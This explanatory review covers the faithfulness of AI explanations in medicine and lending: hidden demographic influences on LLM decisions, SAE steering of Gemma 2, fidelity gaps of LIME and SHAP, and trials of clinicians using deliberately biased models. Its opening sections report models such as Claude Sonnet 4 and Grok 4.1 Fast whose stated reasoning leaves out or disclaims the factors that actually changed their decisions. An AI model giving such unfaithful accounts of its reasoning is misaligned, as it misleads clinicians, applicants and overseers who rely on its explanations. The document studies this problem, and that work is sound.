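Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a larger search on decisions about job candidates, loans and university places. They used software to propose facts that might matter, edit thousands of applications and compare seven models' decisions. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. By this standard, several models had unmentioned preferences related to race or gender, typically worth 2 to 6 percentage points. In the models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, all the gender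 preferences favoured women and all the race or ethnicity preferences favoured minorities.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be misleading even if every fact in it is true. They added a sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision. The model described the applicant's debts as too high for a loan in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Neither version gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. A medical model could do something similar with an ambiguous finding, such as a slightly raised heart rate, and a clinician who checked the record would find that the heart rate really was raised.

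Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the other models. For one concept related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a fact doesn't always mean acknowledging that it affected the decision. On loans, Grok described such facts as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which would be false whenever they had changed the decision.

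### Turning up a feature linked to Black patients

In a clinical example from *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) changed a language model's internal state instead of the patient's record.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ahsan and Wallace used SAEs with about 16,000 features. Researchers infer what a feature stands for from the text that activates it most strongly, which involves some guesswork. For example, one feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" in a public catalogue responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

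Ahsan and Wallace studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries to find the features in each model that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", to conditions more common among Black patients, including high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to mentions of prison, gunshot wounds and cocaine.

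They then turned this feature up while the model read a new note, a technique called steering. If z is the list of feature values and r is the position of the chosen feature, steering replaces z_r with

z_r + α · z_max

where z_max is the largest value in the list and α sets the strength. The SAE converts the altered list back into the model's own numbers, and the model carries on from there. The text of the note stays the same.

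The researchers gave the model 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They told it to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no and give its reasoning.

| Model | Feature turned up | Change in share judged at risk | Outputs that stated the intended race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +51 points | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −1 point | 80% |
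| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +80 points | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +9 points | 100% |

Ahsan and Wallace searched the reasoning for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. In one case, the smaller model had answered "No" before steering because the note gave no sign of such a risk. After steering, it labelled the patient African American and answered "Yes", citing the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A nurse who read those reasons might well prepare for a violent patient, and could not tell that the model had answered "No" before someone strengthened a feature linked to race.

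### How much the experiment proves

The experiment shows that a model can produce medical-sounding reasons for its answer even when an internal feature linked to race has changed that answer. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose the steering strength using a score that rose with the share of "Yes" answers and fell as the text became less fluent. This is a sensible way to test whether the feature can affect the answer, but it favours settings with a large effect. The figures of 51 and 80 points therefore can't be read as the effect of writing "Black" in a patient's record.

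Steering may also have changed more than the patient's race. The feature responds to prison and gunshot wounds as well, so turning it up may have suggested violence directly. An association between Black identity and violence would still be disturbing, but part of the increase might not depend on the model treating the patient as Black.

The comparison with white patients is inexact. The researchers found the feature for Black patients in the middle layer of each model, but the candidates for a "white" feature in that layer also responded to phrases like "white blood cell". They had to use features from later layers instead, and steering at a different layer may have a different effect.

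The claim about the reasoning has weaknesses too. A keyword search would miss an indirect reference to race, such as a remark about the patient's background. The instructions also made the model state the patient's race at the top of its output, so a reader would have seen "African American" just above the answer. The output therefore concealed only the connection between race and the answer. Having already stated the patient's race, the model may also have been less likely to repeat it in the reasoning. Running the test without that first line would help to show whether this happened.

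Both models are very small by current standards. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b, but did not report steering it.

### Removing the feature

Switching off a feature that carries an unwanted association might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, in which the model had to invent a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 patients for each condition and counted how many were Black. They also tried adding a request to avoid stereotypes.

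| Condition | Model | No change | Request to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than prompting the model, but some difference by race should remain in the output because two of these conditions are more common among Black women.

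They then tried more realistic tasks. For the same three conditions, they inserted either "African-American" or "white" into real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk. They also used 100 pairs of cases to ask whether a patient should get pain medication. They measured the gap between the two versions in log-odds, where a gap of 0.51 means the odds of a "Yes" are about 1.7 times as high for the Black patient.

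The largest gap was 0.51, for uterine fibroids. The gap was 0.15 for cocaine abuse and 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. On pain medication, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients and the larger one slightly favoured white patients. All these differences were statistically significant but far smaller than the effects of steering.

This time, switching off every feature related to race reduced the gap by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and had no effect on the other three results. Switching off such features in five layers at once did not help either. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, but for cocaine abuse it reversed the gap, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

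Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a long clinical note, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical information. If so, removing the information about race would also remove medical information. An auditor would also still have to answer the sort of question the tool was meant to answer, such as whether an active "kidney disease" feature represented the patient's kidneys or partly the patient's race.

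In these realistic tasks, the models could reply only "Yes" or "No", so they gave no reasoning to check. The finding that they left race out of their reasons comes entirely from the steering experiment.

### Explanations of medical answers after an identity swap

A few studies have compared written medical explanations across identities, but they mostly did not measure whether the explanations left out the effect of race or sex. *Beyond Accuracy* added a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and ran them on six models. The answer differed from the answer to the original question in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. The models ran at a setting that allows random variation, and the study did not compare this figure with how often the answers changed by chance. Some of the edited questions also made no sense, because the software put the same kind of sentence in front of every case. One began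 with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman".

GPT-4o mini then flagged 3,128 signs of stereotyping in the explanations and put most of them in a category called "Other". No clinician checked the flags, and some are hard to interpret as stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o mini flagged one explanation because it favoured a diagnosis of a tumour for a Black woman and "may reflect an implicit bias". The explanation doesn't state that bias, which is an inference from the change of diagnosis.

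In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the pronouns in medical questions, between "he", "she" and "they", and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning across the versions. The average similarity was about 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning. They then read pairs with some of the lowest scores. In some, the model treated a different symptom as decisive, and in others it added or dropped a step in the patient's care. As in the loan example, a reader of one version would see an ordinary medical argument with no sign that a pronoun had shaped it. However, some of the differences might also have appeared if the researchers had run the same question twice.

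Identity can also affect how easy an explanation is to read, and so whether a patient can question it. In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza (2025) used one small model, Llama-3-8B, to generate 42,000 pieces of medical advice for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The advice for intersex patients and for Indigenous patients was longer and harder to read. All of the advice was difficult, at well above school level on average, so the differences between groups may matter less than the overall difficulty.

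### When identity is a proper reason

A model is not always biased if its answer changes when the patient's race or sex is changed. Sex matters to a diagnosis of ovarian cancer, so a model should take it into account. Aljohani and colleagues separate facts that should not affect urgency if the child's condition is the same, such as race, insurance and housing, from facts that sometimes should, such as a recent hospital stay or an ambulance crew calling ahead. A model can use context and still pass their test. After extra training on triage cases, Qwen2.5-7B changed its urgency rating in fewer than 5% of cases when an added line gave the child's race, but raised it in every case when the line reported a seizure.

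The gap for uterine fibroids is harder to classify. Fibroids are more common among Black women, so a doctor estimating risk before examining anyone might reasonably consider race. Ahsan and Wallace count the gap as bias because their task was to look for evidence in one patient's notes, and the frequency of fibroids in the wider population is irrelevant to that. Someone who read the question as asking for an overall estimate of risk could disagree. Ahsan and Wallace also don't want models to lose all information about race, since forcing equal results for every group could stop a model from using medical facts associated with race.

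If a patient's race or sex changed the output, the explanation should mention it, whether or not it was a good reason for the change. The clinician can then check that a good reason applies to this patient, or object to a bad one. Leaving it out prevents both, so a hospital can call the explanation unfaithful without first deciding whether the model was unfair.

### Race can affect a score without appearing in the list of reasons

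Identity swaps work best on text, where a researcher can change a word. Many risk scores have no input for race, but their other inputs can carry the same information. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. If a sepsis model used such a pattern, a faithful explanation, such as a SHAP chart, would list the patient's blood pressure and breathing rate but not race. Those inputs would look medically sound, so a reader would naturally conclude that race played no part.

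Ahsan and Wallace found the same thing in hospital notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned the patient's race, yet in the larger model the single feature linked to Black patients distinguished them from white patients with an AUC of 0.72. Deleting the word "Black" from a record would therefore leave much of the information about race in place.

Images are the best-known case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that models can recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. A later study, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested whether models could predict demographics from heart ultrasound videos. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, but were much worse at predicting race and did not transfer well between hospitals. To predict race, they seemed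 to rely on other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data.

Even if one model can recognise race, that does not show that a model trained to find pneumonia uses it. A heat map can't show whether it does, just as it couldn't reveal the effect of the mobile scanner in the earlier tuberculosis example. An identity swap is little help either, because nobody can change the race of an X-ray the way they can change a word, and a risk score with no column for race has nothing to swap. The score would pass the test automatically, even if it depended heavily on postcode. For these models, a hospital has to compare results across groups of real patients, for example by checking whether the model misses more disease in Black patients than in white patients.

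### Do misleading explanations make people trust a biased model?

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How Do I Fool You?*, tested this with a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They showed explanations of the model to people with legal knowledge and asked whether they would trust it. Participants were far more willing to trust the model when the explanation listed acceptable factors, such as a defendant's record, and left out race and gender. That explanation still matched the model's decisions closely, so a high fidelity score would not have revealed the omission. Developers can also produce such explanations deliberately to hide discrimination.

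The study was about courts, and participants judged a whole model rather than its output for one person. Clinicians usually see one patient at a time and can compare the explanation with that patient. This may help when the explanation contains a false statement about the patient, but it is less likely to help when everything the explanation states is true and it omits the patient's race.

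## Are explanations less accurate for some groups of patients?

An explanation method can mislead people about one group of patients even when the developer is honest and applies it in the same way to everyone, because it may describe the model less accurately for that group. Researchers have found such differences in data on incomes, law students and defendants, and mostly smaller ones in intensive care data. There is much less evidence that marginalised patients in particular get the worst explanations.

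Dai and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant inputs, such as the name of the hospital and the patient's postcode. The explanations for male patients show this accurately, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for female patients wrongly give fever and heart rate as the reasons. Those reasons look medically sound, so doctors follow the model and misdiagnose more women than men. If the model were equally inaccurate for both sexes, a hospital that compared only the model's error rates would find no difference.

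### How to measure a fidelity gap

A fidelity gap is a difference between groups in how closely an explanation matches the model. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, write B for the black-box model and E for the simple model that explains it. For N patients,

Fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i L( B(x_i), E(x_i) )

Here x_i is the record of patient i, and L measures how well the two outputs match. In the simplest version, L is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, so fidelity is the share of patients for whom the explanation model gives the same output as the black box. Fidelity doesn't depend on the patient's true diagnosis, so an explanation model that matched the black box on every patient, including its mistakes, would have perfect fidelity.

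Write F for the fidelity across all patients and F_j for the fidelity within group j. The largest shortfall of any group from the average is

Δ = max_j ( F − F_j )

and the mean gap between groups is

Δ_group = [ 2 / (G(G − 1)) ] Σ_{k<j} | F_k − F_j |

where G is the number of groups. The second formula takes the difference in fidelity for every pair of groups and averages these differences.

Suppose a surrogate matches the black box for 95% of 900 patients in a large group and 75% of 100 patients in a small one. Its overall fidelity is 93%, and the small group falls 18 points below that average and 20 points below the large group. If the two rates are swapped, the gap between the groups is still 20 points, but overall fidelity drops to 77%. The largest shortfall from the average is then only 2 points, because the large group mostly determines the average. An auditor who reports only the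 shortfall may therefore miss a problem that affects most patients.

Balagopalan and colleagues also calculated both gaps using the AUC and the mean error as L. The AUC here is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a patient the black box flagged than to one it did not flag. The mean error is the average of E minus B.

### How a surrogate can make a model look fairer

The mean error matters because people may use a surrogate to judge whether the black box is fair. One common test of fairness, called demographic parity, compares the share of each group that a model selects, for example for a programme of extra care. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

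(gap in the surrogate) − (gap in the black box) = (mean error in group A) − (mean error in group B)

For each patient, the surrogate's output equals the black box's output plus some error. If we average over group A, the surrogate's selection rate equals the black box's rate plus the mean error in that group. The same holds for group B. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the groups' selection rates under the surrogate equals the gap under the black box plus the difference between the groups' mean errors.

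Suppose the black box selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, while its surrogate selects 32% and 26%:

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box selects | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Surrogate selects | 32% | 26% | 6 points |
| Mean error | −8 points | +6 points | −14 points |

Someone judging the model by its surrogate would see a gap of 6 points instead of 20. This 14-point reduction equals the difference between the two mean errors, −8 and +6.

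Checking how often the surrogate agrees with the black box might not reveal this. In the example, the two could agree on 92% of group A and 94% of group B. Fidelity would then look high and similar in both groups, even though the surrogate hid most of the inequality. A less accurate surrogate that selected 8 points too few in both groups would still show the full 20-point gap. The direction of the errors therefore matters for judging fairness, as well as their number.

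The theorem covers only demographic parity, which is not always the right test in medicine, because a model should select more people from a group in which the disease is more common. Balagopalan and colleagues note that similar results could be derived for other tests. If a test compared only people who have the disease, for example, only the errors on those people would count.

### What the audit found

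To see how large the gaps are in practice, Balagopalan and colleagues used four public datasets:

- incomes of 48,842 adults, compared by sex
- bar exam results of 20,427 law students, compared across five racial groups
- deaths among 21,139 patients in intensive care, compared by sex
- reoffending among 6,150 defendants, compared across two racial groups

For each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression without sex or race as an input. They treated both as black boxes, although people can read a regression directly. They explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates that cover all cases at once: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. They tested the explanations on a tenth of the data, which they had not used to train the models or the explanations.

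The table gives the results for the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement with the model:

| Data | LIME: largest shortfall | LIME: mean gap | Tree: largest shortfall | Tree: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Law school (race) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

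The largest LIME shortfall, 21.4 points, was in the law-school data. It varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the test set had only about 2,000 students across five groups. LIME's gaps were much smaller for the logistic regressions, at 2.4 points or less, probably because LIME fits a linear model and a logistic regression is already close to linear.

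In the intensive-care data, the only medical data in the audit, LIME's largest shortfall was under 1 point for both models. But the decision tree that imitated the logistic regression had an AUC gap of 8.1 points between men and women, the largest in the main results for the two surrogates. The regression's own AUC differed by only 3.6 points between the sexes. The regression also selected men and women at nearly equal rates, so a model that looks fair can have a surrogate that describes one sex much less accurately.

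The size of the gap depends on the measure. For the same tree, it was 8.1 points in AUC but 1.2 points in simple agreement. The regression predicted death for only about 4% of the test patients, roughly 85 people, and the AUC depends heavily on how the tree ranked them. Agreement depends too little on them, since a tree that predicted survival for everyone would still agree with the regression about 96% of the time. The regression's accuracy was also the same in every repetition, which suggests that the researchers reused the same test patients. If so, the small spread they report for the gap does not show how much it would change with different patients.

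Low average accuracy can be a bigger problem than a gap between groups, because explanations that match the model only about half the time are of little use to any group. Qureshi and colleagues found that LIME's explanation model reached the same decision as the random forest in only 53.8% of cases on data about diabetic eye disease, compared with 98.3% on data about breast cancer.

### The worst-served group was not always the minority

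For the trees and GAMs, Balagopalan and colleagues reported which group had the lowest fidelity in each of 16 combinations of data, model and surrogate. The group with the lowest fidelity was the largest group in seven combinations, the smallest in six, and a racial group of intermediate size in the other three, all from the law-school data. In all four intensive-care combinations, fidelity was lower for the less numerous sex, though some of those gaps were under 1 point.

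These results don't support a general rule that minorities get worse explanations. A hospital would have to measure fidelity for each group it is concerned about, instead of assuming that the smallest group gets the worst explanations.

### SHAP's perfect score

SHAP had no fidelity gap in the main audit because its scores always add up to the model's output. But they can add up even when they credit an input the model ignores, as in the postcode example, so a gap of zero doesn't show that SHAP is equally faithful for all groups.

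The gaps in accuracy between groups appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, and LIME's gaps also tended to grow. Clinicians usually see short lists of inputs like these, which are least accurate for patients whose scores depend on many small factors.

Dai and colleagues used tests that depend on the features an explanation ranks highest, and SHAP did much worse. They compared six methods for explaining logistic regressions and neural networks, using non-medical data about German borrowers, school students and defendants. The six methods were LIME, SHAP, three methods based on gradients, and MAPLE, which also fits simple models near each case.

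Their main test of fidelity takes the five inputs that the explanation ranks highest and leaves them alone. It then adds a little random noise to all the other inputs, 1,000 times, and measures how far the model's predicted probability h moves on average:

prediction gap = E | h(x) − h(x̃) |

Here x is the original record and x̃ the noisy one. If the other inputs really are unimportant, the prediction should hardly move. A large movement means that the explanation has missed something. They also tested three other qualities besides fidelity, and counted how often the two groups in each dataset differed significantly:

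| What they tested | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Fidelity: the prediction gap | 11 of 36 |
| Fidelity: overlap of the top five inputs with the regression's largest weights | 2 of 18 |
| Sparsity: how many inputs get a sizeable score | 11 of 36 |
| Stability: how much the explanation changes when the inputs change slightly | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency: how much it changes when the method runs again on the same case | 1 of 36 |

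Of the 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference. Integrated Gradients had the highest rate, at 33.3% of its comparisons, followed by SHAP at 29.6%. The rate was 11.1% for LIME and 3.7% for MAPLE. So SHAP can look like the fairest method or one of the least fair, depending on whether the test uses all its scores or only the highest ones.

Of the 162 tests, 30 (18.5%) were significant, compared with about eight expected by chance at the usual threshold. But each test used only five repetitions, too few for any single result to remain significant after a strict correction for so many comparisons. The tests also counted differences in either direction, so the disadvantaged group did not necessarily have the worse explanation in all 30 cases.

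Dai and colleagues conclude that gaps are more likely for complex models. Seven of the 11 significant prediction gaps were for neural networks and four were for regressions. That split is weak evidence by itself, but the gaps for neural networks also tended to be wider. They don't regard every difference as unfair. If a model uses more inputs for one group, a faithful explanation for that group should be longer, and shortening it to match explanations for other groups would make it less faithful.

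### Why the gaps arise

It seems natural to blame small numbers. In a survey of research on fair explanations, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that minority groups often lie in parts of the data with few examples, where simple approximations of the model are less accurate. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested this and three other possible causes separately. They simulated 20,000 people in an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, trained models on them and explained the models with LIME. The largest gaps in fidelity, all for neural networks, were:

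| What differed in the simulation | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| The disadvantaged group's share of the training data | 1.6 points |
| Whether the model lacked an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| How much of the disadvantaged group's range of values the training data covered | 4.5 points |
| Whether an input had the same relationship to the outcome in both groups | 27.6 points |

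Being a small share of the training data made little difference by itself. When the neural network didn't have group membership as an input, the gap was about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. In this test, the inputs were related to the outcome in the same way for both groups, so the model could learn about one group from data on the other.

The gap grew when the training data excluded all members of the disadvantaged group below a certain value on one input. Similarly, in the earlier example of uninsured people who reach hospital only when very ill, the training data would contain few mild cases from that group, even if it included many uninsured patients.

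The gap was largest when an input had opposite effects in the two groups. In medicine, for example, few past visits may be a sign of good health among people who can easily see a doctor but of untreated illness among people who can't. The 27.6-point gap came from an extreme version, in which the input's effect was reversed and three times as strong in the disadvantaged group. When the effect was reversed but equally strong, the gap was 3.7 points. The gaps in the table therefore depend on how strong the researchers made each effect, and their ranking could differ in real data.

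Including each person's group as a model input reduced the gap in explanation accuracy between groups from 27.6 to 5.9 points when another input had opposite effects in different groups, because the network could learn a separate pattern for each group. But it raised the gap from 0.8 to about 4.5 points when the training data covered only a fifth of the disadvantaged group's range. A hospital that removes race from a model to make it fairer could therefore either narrow or widen the gap in explanation accuracy.

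Mhasawade and colleagues then used real income data, and the results only partly matched the simulation. For example, leaving out nationality slightly reduced the gap for the neural network, whereas leaving out a relevant input had increased it in the simulation. They treated men as the disadvantaged group in these data because women's incomes were easier to predict. They tested only LIME, so other explanation methods may respond differently.

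The explanation methods themselves may contribute to these gaps, along with differences in people's circumstances. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six attribution methods to GPT-2 and four models based on BERT, an older kind of language model. They used pairs of sentences that were identical except for gendered words, such as "he" and "she". To test faithfulness, they removed or weakened the words that the explanation ranked highest and measured the effect on the model's output. All six methods could show significant gender gaps, even when the researchers trained the models only on data they considered unbiased. The researchers conclude that the methods are mainly responsible.

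The tasks were to identify the gender in a sentence, spot stereotypes and predict reoffending, so gender mattered more to the answers than it would for most medical notes. The models are also small and old by current standards.

### Can different training close the gaps?

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make LIME fairer with a technique called Just Train Twice. LIME's altered copies are artificial and don't belong to any group, so nobody can balance them by sex or race. The technique looks for copies that are hard to imitate instead:

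1. Fit LIME's linear model as usual.
2. Find the copies for which it gives a different answer from the black box.
3. Give those copies more weight and fit the linear model again.

For neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but had no effect on the reoffending data. The improvement was statistically significant only on the income data, and only at a lenient 10% threshold. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. Average fidelity hardly changed, so the technique did not reduce the gaps by making explanations worse overall.

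For the decision trees, the researchers repeated cases from smaller groups until every group was the same size. On most datasets, this did not reduce the gaps. In intensive care, it looked promising for the neural network but substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression. Balancing the data used to train the black box also had mixed results. The AUC gap fell from 8.1 to 5.8 points for the tree explaining the intensive-care regression, but rose from 5.8 to 10.8 for the tree explaining the law-school neural network.

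The researchers also trained fairer black boxes, designed to make it difficult for a second network to predict each person's sex or race from their outputs. In the law-school data, the tree's gap in agreement was 0.8 points for the fairer model, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary one trained on similarly unbalanced results. The tree's AUC gap fell from 21.7 points to 7.0. But the fairer model was poor at predicting who would pass, with an AUC of only 0.62. In the intensive-care data, keeping only ten inputs that revealed little about a patient's sex reduced the gaps in agreement to 0.6 points or less, although the trees still had AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points.

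Newer methods can aim at equality more directly, but they may equalise the wrong thing. Popoola and Sheppard describe one by Wang and Wu that changes the data, without retraining the model, until the attributions have the same distribution in every group. If the model relies more on postcode for one group, accurate attributions should differ between groups, and making them match could hide the problem an auditor was looking for. Equal fidelity is a safer target, but a method can easily reach it by making the explanations worse for the better-served group. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

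### Do fidelity gaps lead to worse decisions?

Balagopalan and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect of fidelity gaps on decisions. It concerned law-school admissions, not medicine. An imaginary admissions officer saw a model's prediction of whether an applicant would pass the bar exam, together with an explanation that was either good or poor. The chance that the officer decided correctly was:

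| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The researchers held average fidelity at 85% and gradually widened the fidelity gap between men and women. Decisions became less accurate for the group with worse explanations. The United States has more than 60,000 applicants a year, and the researchers estimated that the fidelity gap alone would lead to over 200 wrong decisions among them.

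This result depends heavily on the numbers in the table. The two for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, and the two for poor explanations are the researchers' assumptions. If the model is right 90% of the time, replacing a good explanation with a poor one would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but that loss is calculated from these numbers and nobody measured it.

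The simulation behind the table also assumes that a poor explanation helps people notice when the model is wrong. In the illustration by Dai and colleagues, the poor explanation instead gave doctors convincing medical reasons to trust a bad model. The simulation leaves out this danger, so it may understate the harm. The paper reporting the simulation calls for studies with real users, and only experiments with clinicians can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

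### Race, language, disability and skin tone

Balagopalan and colleagues compared intensive-care patients only by sex, and the studies by Dai, Mhasawade and Dhaini and their colleagues used non-medical data. So none of these studies measured whether explanations are less faithful for patients of a particular race, patients who speak another language or disabled patients. Popoola and Sheppard state that a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues found lower fidelity for minority patients. But Dai and colleagues describe the same paper as extending SHAP to explain unfairness in models, a different subject, so the claim needs checking.

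Medical researchers sometimes have the data to check whether explanations are less accurate for some groups. *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* describes a model that identifies hospital patients who may need treatment for misuse of alcohol or drugs. The researchers compared the model's errors by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. They also applied LIME to 2,000 hospital encounters and reported the median of how well it fitted the model. A median can stay high even if LIME fits badly for every patient in a group that makes up a tenth of the total. Calculating the fit separately for each group would take little extra work.

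There is evidence of a related problem with skin tone in the labels that some explanations depend on. Some systems explain a diagnosis by naming signs, such as redness or scaling, which they learn to recognise from images that people have labelled. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined these labels in SkinCon, a collection of skin images. Within the same disease, the odds that the labels included erythema (redness) were only 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If half the images of light skin had that label, about 15% of the images of dark skin would have it. Labels for unusually dark or light patches were more likely on dark skin, and those for raised bumps and scaling showed no clear difference.

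Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the labellers may have missed it, or the images may have shown less of it. Either way, a system trained on these labels could leave inflammation out of its explanations for patients with dark skin. Comparing the explanations with the labels would not expose the omission, because the labels have the same gap.

An audit by race or disability also needs enough patients in each group. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, notes that a clean result can mean three things: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. The same applies to audits of fidelity. Among the 12 Asian patients in the Sepsis ImmunoScore's training data, a single mismatch between an explanation and the model would change the fidelity by more than 8 percentage points. Combining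 characteristics makes the groups even smaller, which is why Balagopalan and colleagues left out combinations of sex and race.

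## Do explanations help clinicians notice wrong or biased outputs?

Experiments suggest that a poor explanation is more likely to reassure clinicians than to alert them to a model's mistakes. Explanations have often helped clinicians follow a model when it was right, but have seldom helped them reject it when it was wrong. In some experiments, explanations made the model's mistakes more persuasive.

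### What an experiment has to separate

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare an explained output with the same output unexplained, because clinicians who do better with an explained output than with no AI may have benefited only from the output. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants diagnosed strep throat remotely. With a standard clinical rule, they identified on average 10% of the patients who had it. With a model's advice, they identified between 60% and 62%, whether the advice came with each feature's contribution, with examples or only with information on the model's performance. Almost all the improvement in finding sick patients therefore came from the advice, not the explanations.

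They also have to separate the cases in which the model is right from those in which it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which it is right, the overall effect of an explanation on accuracy is

Δ = p × Δ_right + (1 − p) × Δ_wrong

where Δ_right and Δ_wrong are the changes in clinicians' accuracy in the two sorts of case. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 points when the model is wrong. With a model that is right 90% of the time, clinicians gain 2.5 points overall, and the explanation looks helpful. For a group of patients for whom the same model is right only 70% of the time, they lose 2.5 points.

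An explanation can also be right or wrong independently of the output. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes one way to test the effect of a wrong explanation separately. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the model's dose, and then saw that dose with reasons the researchers had secretly scrambled. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations in medical imaging, reports that explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the output. Explanations full of errors made people do worse when the model was right, and correct explanations led them to agree with the model when it was wrong.

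### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan made most of these distinctions in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment published in JAMA. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

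The first two cases came without AI and gave a baseline. In the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a model with a built-in bias. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the biases:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
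- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high COPD score whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter

Each clinician saw only one of the three models, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were standard. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see them with Grad-CAM heat maps. The clinicians did not know which model they were seeing.

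| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard models raised it, and heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss. That recovery was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out that heat maps help against bias. Even a recovery of 7.2 points, however, would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

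The heat maps were meant to make the fault easy to see. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the example of body fat in overweight patients whom the model classified as having heart failure. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to realise from such maps that the model was malfunctioning and ignore it.

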